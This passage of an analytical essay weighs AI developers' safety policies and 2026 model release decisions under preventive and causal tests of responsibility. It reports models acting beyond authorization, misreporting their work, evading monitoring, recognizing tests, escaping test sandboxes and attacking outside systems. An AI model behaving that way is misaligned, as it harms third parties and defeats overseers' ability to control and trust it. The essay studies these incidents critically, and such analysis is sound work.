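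These difficulties don't justify the change without the preventive argument. A company that can't protect a model from a hostile state can still decline to build it. Declining would be expensive, but the old promise was supposed to hold even then. To justify the change, Anthropic also has to argue that declining would make the world less safe, and by its own account that is not yet true.

The old exception already covered careless rivals, but it compared Anthropic with a developer that lacked equivalent safeguards, so it did not fit a future in which nobody could build adequate ones. That may be why Anthropic rewrote the policy. The rewrite also changed the default from stopping unless Anthropic could justify an exception (version 2.2) to allowing it to continue unless one of a few narrow commitments applies (version 3.0).

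Karnofsky has defended the new version. He argues that the old policy set goals the company could not achieve, and that it pressured staff to declare models safe because any other finding would have stopped the business. He also distinguishes failing to show that a risk is low from showing that it is high.

The last argument is the strongest. Suppose the best available tests can only show that a model's chance of enabling a pandemic is between 0.1% and 5%. A company that has promised to prove the chance is below 1% must stop, but its rivals carry on because the government will act only on proof that the chance is above 1%. The company has then given up its position without the evidence to persuade anyone else to stop.

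However, the people at risk might ask why they should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. But they also stop rivals from selling the same medicine untested, whereas an AI company's rivals might release a similar system even if the company holds its own back. So Karnofsky's argument, like Anthropic's, depends on what the rivals would do.

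The new policy doesn't remove the pressure to declare models safe. Staff now also have a reason to conclude that competitors are close and careless, or that the benefits of continuing are large. They can also change the thresholds. On 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off date for its next risk report, Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research. It explained that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect dramatic acceleration. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it, and thinks they should face a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

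Critics object that Anthropic broke a promise. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin complained, among other things, that version 3 abandons the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

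That list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It doesn't replace the promise, which was useful because it told outsiders what the company would do even when it preferred not to. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, but nobody can rely much on a commitment that a company may rewrite shortly before it becomes inconvenient.

Someone who accepts the preventive test can still think Anthropic should have kept its promise. Because of it, employees may have joined the company and lawmakers may have felt less need to act. But the promise was meant to benefit everyone at risk, and they might release Anthropic from it if keeping it would make them less safe, though Anthropic did not ask them.

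### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This part of the old approach remains because it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

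Anthropic's plans for itself differ more from its recommendations for all developers when the dangers are greater. If AI could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic says every developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including a group backed by a major state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

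Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report. For each kind of catastrophe, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also address the comparison with its competitors, the effect of that comparison on its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

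None of these is an estimate of what would happen if Anthropic withheld the model, which is what the preventive test requires. The omission matters because Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis compares developers with each other, not the outcomes of one developer's choices. In the three-developer example, a developer with an 85% failure rate could truthfully say its system was safer than its rivals', but it would still raise the total risk by taking part.

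Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body, meant to represent the public interest, that chooses some of the directors. When marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, however, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

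This check is useful because an argument from replaceability is easy to abuse. Its weakness is that Anthropic's executives have a large say in when it applies. The four matters come up when the company relies *partly* on marginal risk, and the extra approval only when marginal risk plays a major role. The policy gives no figure for either threshold, or for when industry-wide risk counts as high. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

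Outside reviewers could help with this. Anthropic must use at least one when a report covers models that pass the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The Trust can also request a review at any other time, though Zvi notes that it did not request a review of the August 2026 report.

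### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old policy was conditional on what a model could do, and some of its new commitments also depend on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix, and version 3.4 has three of them. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that passes the threshold for automated AI research.

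| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that *all* competitors with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
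| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

When Anthropic is far ahead, the preventive and causal tests mostly agree, because nobody else is about to cause the same catastrophe. When every competitor is safe, Anthropic can't claim to be displacing a careless one. No scenario in the appendix covers the hard case, in which rivals are both close and careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

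The standard of evidence in Anthropic's appendix favours continuing. Suppose the careful developer doesn't know whether its rivals are close or far behind. Each rival has an 80% chance of reaching the dangerous level if they are close, and a 20% chance if they are far behind. Taking part lowers the total risk by 3.7 percentage points if the rivals are close, but raises it by about 33 points if they are far behind. The developer would therefore have to be about 90% sure that its rivals were close before taking part lowered the risk on average. Under the appendix, however, the promise to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that the rivals are not close. If the developer thought the two cases equally likely, taking part would raise the risk by almost 15 points on average and fail the preventive test, but the developer would have no commitment to delay.

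Much also depends on the word "soon", which the policy does not define. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few months counts as soon, Anthropic will hardly ever be in the lead for the purposes of its own policy.

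In the second scenario, one careless competitor cancels the promise. The promise is therefore poorly suited to a race between two careful developers and a careless one, where the careful two could lower the total risk by withdrawing together. A more useful commitment would name the competitors whose behaviour Anthropic can affect and offer to hold back if they did too.

Anthropic can also slow down even when no commitment requires it. In April 2026 it clarified that it is free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Mathur reports that Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the company's November decision to delay training its next model, and that it wanted to meet a higher standard first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced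 models, which would mean withholding finished models as well as postponing a new one.

Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence that Anthropic used one of the commitments about competitors, because most of the policy doesn't concern them. A voluntary pause shows that the company can hold back under competition, but not whether it will do so next time.

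### Whether Anthropic has relied on marginal risk

The two Risk Reports of 2026 argue mainly that the absolute risk is low. The February report concluded that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism is an example of the gap Karnofsky describes, and it doesn't show that the risk was high.

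Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known flaws is low. Zvi reports that it rates the danger from automated research as low, with less confidence than before, and the danger from biological weapons as low but not negligible. A company that believes its absolute risk is low doesn't need to appeal to marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report discusses marginal risk, but its conclusions give little reason to think Anthropic has yet had to use the special procedure.

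A risk rated "low" can still carry large expected harm. In Zvi's account, Anthropic estimates the chances that a well-resourced group will attempt an unprecedented biological weapon, that it will succeed, and that someone will then use the weapon or release it by accident. Its high-end total is about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, and other estimates it gives are as low as 1 in 20,000. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so a 0.2% annual chance of it carries at least as much expected harm as a 2% annual chance of another COVID-19. Anthropic says that even a 1% chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Zvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, partly because countries have tried to build such weapons before.

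Enforcing an absolute limit on risk depends on how well a company knows its own systems. The same report describes a safeguard that failed even though the policy required it. For almost a year, about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people ran without the filters for biological questions, because traffic from a company that collected human feedback was labeled as internal use. Anthropic disclosed the error itself and was mainly worried that it might have made similar ones elsewhere.

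Both reports also discuss the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company. In the February report, these include making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. In August the company concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Zvi sees some merit in these claims but says Anthropic can't be objective about them. The arguments are largely preventive, since a good example is valuable mainly because it changes what other developers do. If such benefits ever determine a decision, that decision will in substance depend on marginal risk, however the report describes it.

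### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found references to marginal risk relative to competitors' models in at least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI introduced its clause on adjusting safeguards in April 2025. If OpenAI adjusts its safeguards under this clause, it must stay better protected than the rival, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change and share information to support its claim.

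The condition about overall risk matters more than the one about staying safer than rivals. If the careful developer relaxed its safeguards and its failure rate rose from 70% to 85%, it would still be safer than its rivals at 90%, but the total risk would rise from 82.7% to 87.6%. A developer that read the clause as permission to be only slightly safer than the worst company would therefore do a lot of damage.

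In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision that allows it to adjust the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

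That makes sense if "publicly available" means that anyone can download the weights, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing an equivalent model. It makes less sense if the rival's weights are also secret. Suppose thieves have a 30% chance of stealing the rival's model and an independent 10% chance of stealing the careful developer's. They then have a 37% chance of getting at least one. If the careful developer lowered its security to match the rival's, that chance would rise to 51%.

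Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the most serious level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. This is the but-for test applied in advance, and it fails as it does for the two arsonists. If two companies released models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would uniquely enable it, so both could stay below that level. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the wording in practice.

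Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for a material improvement over publicly available research and tools, which might include other companies' models. Both standards come closer to the preventive test because they count only what a release adds. But they don't count the rivals a release displaces or the help it gives defenders, and the baseline can rise with each new release.

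Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they doubt companies can safely use competitors as the baseline. A company would have to show that the other model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies struggle to show the first even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely needed them. The second is harder still, because a rival may keep its safeguards secret.

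The last step can fail even when the company is right about its rival. Accidents become more common as more people use poorly protected models. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than they could with either alone. And if several companies have similar clauses, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards at once.

Other industries use comparisons differently. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Under a similar rule, AI companies would have to match a careful competitor, whereas clauses about careless rivals can let them all fall to the standard of the worst company.

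These objections apply most directly to lowering safeguards. Anthropic's current policy commits it to keeping ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and the company considers competitors mainly when deciding whether to continue building and releasing models. That decision still requires reliable information about competitors' abilities and safeguards, so the problems with the first two steps remain.

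### The European code and American statutes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its security commitment exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is a preventive rule with a clear baseline, because a regulator can check whether the more capable model can be downloaded. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether a company may also use competitors as a baseline for safety measures, such as filters against dangerous requests.

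California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

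"Materially contribute" is causal wording, which could cover both companies in a case of overdetermination. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a company can't avoid the law by not deploying a model that thieves might steal.

The statute makes one allowance for what people could get elsewhere. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that companies like Anthropic build. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an excuse, but not a rival's chatbot. As a result, AI companies can't use one another's releases to excuse their own, and the baseline of what is already available doesn't rise with each new model.

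The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled" if it reached 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. If another person chose to do the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. This is tort law's modern approach to misuse, and it gives developers no defence that another company would have supplied the same help. The governor agreed to sign the bill after changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

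| Rule | What it looks at | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic until February 2026 | Absolute risk of its own models, with exceptions for careless rivals | Mainly causal |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Its own models, whatever rivals do | Causal |
| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis | Its risks compared with those of other systems, and the benefits of continuing | Mainly preventive |
| Anthropic in the lead | Rivals' progress, then its own absolute risk | Mixed |
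| Anthropic when all competitors are safe | Rivals' safeguards, which it must match | Mixed |
| Anthropic's general upleveling | A rival's better safeguard | Neither directly |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | Overall risk, while staying safer than the rival | Mainly preventive |
| Google DeepMind's security clause | Whether a similar model has weaker security | Preventive |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" | Whether the scenario depends on this model | But-for version of the causal test |
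| Microsoft and Amazon | What the model adds to existing tools | Preventive, but incomplete |
| EU code's security exemption | Whether a more capable model is free to download | Preventive |
| SB 53 | Material contribution, excluding information available without AI | Mainly causal |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Causing or materially enabling harm | Causal |

These statutes define catastrophic risk in causal terms, but the definitions do not ban causing a catastrophe. SB 53 mainly requires a company to disclose how it handles the risk, report serious incidents and follow its published framework, so the company still decides how much risk to accept. Anthropic handles such laws in a separate compliance framework, which Calvin calls weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. A developer could conclude that its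 marginal risk was low and release a model that posed a catastrophic risk as California defines it without violating SB 53, as long as it had followed its own framework and described the risk honestly.

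## Release decisions of 2026 judged by both tests

AI companies' own rules leave most release decisions to the companies' judgment. Four decisions from 2026 show how they used that judgment. All four concern models that can find and exploit software flaws, so the relevant catastrophe is a severe cyberattack, such as one that shuts down a country's hospitals.

Such an attack can happen more than once, unlike human extinction, so the two tests agree more often here than in the three-developer example.

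| Decision | Test behind the stated reason | Preventive test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations (April) | Preventive | Probably passes | Small objection |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but limits its strongest hacking functions (September) | Mainly causal | Uncertain, though the limits help | Objection of unknown size |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Causal | Probably right to withhold | Right to withhold, but internal use is still risky |
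| Moonshot AI decides to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Preventive, with a doubtful baseline | Uncertain | Strongest objection of the four |

### Claude Mythos Preview

By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). According to Landolt and colleagues, it was also the first model AISI saw carry out a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

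Anthropic gave the model only to a group of partners called Project Glasswing. It also published a 244-page description, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By June the group had grown to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare, since similar abilities would soon spread. This is a preventive reason, because a company that cared only about attacks carried out with its own model would have had no reason to share it with anyone.

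Some people suspected that the announcement was a marketing exercise. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users compared it with earlier announcements, such as GPT-2's, in which a company withheld a model over safety concerns. Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but neither test depends on motives. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with the model, which suggests that its abilities were real.

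At least one rival was close. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* that OpenAI expanded a programme for verified defenders in April and gave its top tier a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. That month OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, which was another large jump in hacking ability. Open-weight models probably took longer. If they were four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

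Defenders used at least some of this time to fix vulnerabilities, as Mozilla's repairs show, but they did not finish. In late October, so many critical vulnerabilities came to light within a week that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thinks efforts to patch the internet have sped up, and that overworked emergency teams are a sign that the system is working.

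The number of disclosures can't show whether defenders are ahead, because it rises both when a defender reports a flaw and when a break-in reveals one. A better measure would be the share of flaws that users patched before anyone exploited them. Some attackers also didn't need to wait for Mythos Preview. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

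The restricted release probably passes the preventive test. Unlike keeping the model from everyone, it let partners repair flaws that attackers might have found later. It also kept attackers from using the model during the repairs, which an immediate public release would not have done. Landolt and colleagues' calculation supports a head start of this kind.

It is less clear that the restriction should have lasted so long. The 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend would have ended on 22 September, but Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic was still keeping the model out of general release in mid-November. By then, a hospital outside the programme could have faced attackers with comparable open-weight models. The hospital could have got some help from Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that Anthropic had released to the public. But according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an online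 guide from mythos.one, that model declines high-risk security requests or passes them to another model.

The causal test gives only a small reason to object, because few people could use the model. But restricted access can leak. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, outsiders reached Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access. If each organization had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in (an invented figure), the yearly chance that at least one did so would be about 10% with 20 organizations and about 53% with 150. Each new partner can repair more software, but it also gives attackers another way in. Anthropic can reduce the danger by cutting off access as soon as it discovers a leak.

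### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one evaluation, it discovered two new vulnerabilities and used them in an attack, although the test was about known flaws.

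OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced tasks such as discovering exploits, according to Fast Company Middle East. At first only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This reason concerns absolute risk, so it is relevant mainly to the causal test. The company did not argue in the announcement that a rival would otherwise do something worse.

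OpenAI gave a partly preventive reason for limiting the hacking functions. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said the company wanted to help businesses stop cyberattacks without empowering attackers. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore had a financial reason to believe that giving defenders access was safe enough.

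If OpenAI had withheld Astra, its customers could have used Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Anthropic had also restricted its model's riskier functions to vetted users, so OpenAI can't claim much credit for drawing customers to a safer model.

OpenAI can more plausibly claim that it replaced its own earlier model with a safer one. After the Hugging Face break-in, it tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If the models differ in the same way on customers' tasks, moving customers from Sol to Astra makes accidents less likely, even though Astra would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

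Other tests make this less certain. Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in AISI's simulated cyber tests, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that AISI saw unprompted simulated attacks more often than with earlier models, though it attributes this result to GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* criticizes general claims about a model's alignment that rest on tests of mundane tasks. A model that behaves well in thousands of ordinary tasks might still behave badly in a rare situation where it could do serious damage.

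It is therefore uncertain whether releasing Astra passes the preventive test when compared with withholding it. The restrictions are easier to defend because open-weight models were months behind, so an unrestricted Astra would have given attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI would also have to consider any effect on the race, since rivals may hurry if they believe its claims about the model. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" that people might come to see as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

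Astra faces a stronger objection under the causal test than Mythos Preview did, because far more people can use Astra. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at Astra's 8.5% success rate would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other filters might block the answer or lead the company to close the account. Still, one successful attempt might be enough for a determined attacker, so the refusal rate alone can't show that Astra's own-cause probability is low.

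### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Origo reports that OpenAI had designed the model not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, and that this was part of the problem. In one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more inclined to mislead people about what it had done.

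OpenAI withheld the model from all outside users. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorisation" or for reporting on its own work. This is a causal reason, because it concerns what OpenAI's own system would do. The company announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when it must have been especially unwelcome. That timing is some evidence that the reason was sincere.

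Under the causal test, this reason would still hold if a rival released a similar model, because the rival's release would not make OpenAI's model any more obedient. Under the preventive test, it depends on whether customers would have switched to the rival. Many would probably have stayed with OpenAI because they already had GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra does something seriously unauthorized in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra in 3, and a rival's new model in 4. If OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra, all its customers switch to it and the rate is 3. If OpenAI withholds it, a share *s* of the customers moves to the rival and the rest stay with GPT-6 Astra. The rate is then

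(1 − s) × 1 + s × 4 = 1 + 3s

Release is better only if *s* is more than two-thirds. If the rival's model misbehaved as often as GPT-6.1 Astra, release could not lower the rate, because the rate would rise only to 3 even if every customer left. OpenAI's decision therefore probably passes the preventive test too, unless a much more careless rival was about to take most of its business.

OpenAI might not keep to its decision in those circumstances, since its framework allows it to adjust safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI's next release also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what the standard is. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most advanced model. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, but the timing is only weak evidence that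 competition affected the decision.

According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's fault may have been milder, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it withheld. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading some kinds of monitoring, which makes good results harder to trust.

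GPT-6.2 is also better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test on recent browser vulnerabilities, it ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions, and it admits that the model is now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. That trade-off favours the causal test over the preventive one, because it makes OpenAI's model less likely to be used in an attack but leaves some defenders with less help.

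### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed hacking material from the training data and from the exercises it used to train the model further. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. No independent party had verified the figures.

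Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their stronger versions for trusted defenders. Moonshot could not control who used its weights once they were public, so it tried to remove some of the ability for everyone.

The filtered model scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, so the filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the other version's score but failed twice as often. If an attack needed five steps in a row and the models succeeded at each step at these rates, filtering would cut the chance of completing the attack from 61% to 35%. That reduction would be useful, but an attacker might retrain the model on the missing material.

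Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers tested for this by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing the result with other open and closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the procedure. A similar test would give better evidence of the danger from Kimi K3.1 Pro than the score of the version Moonshot built.

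Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard compares a new model with what others have already built, so Moonshot was appealing to the preventive test. But the frontier is a doubtful baseline because it includes closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose developers block and monitor dangerous requests. A new open-weight model could be well behind the frontier and still be the best one available to an attacker who can't get past those controls.

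Strong alternatives to Kimi K3.1 Pro were already available. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about flaws in their systems. If GLM-5.3 was about as useful to attackers, publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little to what they could already do. But Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test even after the filtering, so it may have made some attackers more capable.

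Moonshot could also have kept the weights private. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba did so with the full version of its latest flagship model. Shortly before Moonshot's announcement, China's government had proposed a ban on exporting some AI hacking tools, so Moonshot may have had a legal as well as a moral reason for the filtering.

Publication would help some defenders, as an open-weight model helped Hugging Face in July. These defenders include organizations with old software that receives little attention and organizations with sensitive data, which may prefer a model that runs on their own machines. The preventive verdict is therefore uncertain. It depends mostly on how quickly attackers can restore the missing skills and how much better the restored model is than GLM-5.3, neither of which outsiders know.

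The causal objection is stronger because Moonshot can't take the weights back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. If its developer withdraws it after a year, the total risk is 1%. If people keep using published weights for five years, the total risk is about 4.9%. The yearly risk could fall as defences improve or rise as new attack tools appear.

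An attacker's changes to the model would not clear Moonshot under the causal test, because the attacker would still need Moonshot's weights and the company knows that people will modify them. But a weak open-weight model may have a lower own-cause probability than a powerful hosted model with millions of users. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, is therefore too broad in saying that open weights carry "more risk by definition", as quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. His company also competes with open-weight developers.

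### The July break-in and internal use

The harm to Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's tests, not from a release. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. A model can therefore be more dangerous during a test than after its release. Testers often remove a model's restrictions to find out the most it can do, and they may give it tools and hard tasks that encourage it to look for other ways to succeed.

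Ding and Anderson report that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic evaded security controls and attacked outside websites over the summer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI but did not try to break into other companies' sites. A developer therefore has to consider tests by outsiders as well as its own.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it could safely restore these abilities. It says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays". On 20 September, a model in training still got around the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI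 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Under the causal test, a developer should count the harm its system might do at any stage, which changes the verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding the model removed the risk from outside users, but Origo reports that OpenAI may use its base for further training. If a descendant of the model does harm, OpenAI may still have contributed to that harm despite withholding this version. The risk can also rise again before any release, because OpenAI's employees can give internal models access to the company's messages, code and computer systems, which an isolated test would not allow.

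The preventive test would also have counted against the July evaluation as OpenAI ran it. There is no reason to think a rival's agents would have broken into Hugging Face that week if OpenAI's had not, so the company can't say the harm would have happened anyway. The same applies to most accidents during testing. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues America can't pause because China won't. If he is right, that may be a reason to keep training models, but not to train them with weak isolation, because spending a few weeks on better isolation would be unlikely to decide the race.

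Stopping all dangerous evaluations would be a mistake, however, if the developer released its models without knowing what they could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 5% chance of a hidden defect, and that releasing a defective model leads to a catastrophe 10% of the time. Releasing the model without evaluating it carries a 0.5% risk. An evaluation that finds 80% of defects lowers this to 0.1%, but the evaluation itself has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, for a total of about 0.2%. Evaluating the model therefore passes both tests if the developer would otherwise release it. If the developer would otherwise delete the model, evaluating it only adds risk. If better isolation could cut the evaluation's own risk by 90%, the developer would have little excuse for not using it.

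A model that only employees can use also cannot be defended with one of the main preventive arguments for release, which is that customers will choose a careful developer over a careless one. Its developer has to point to other benefits, such as safety research it could not do with a weaker model or a lead it will use to slow the race. Those benefits may be real, but they are less direct and harder for outsiders to check.
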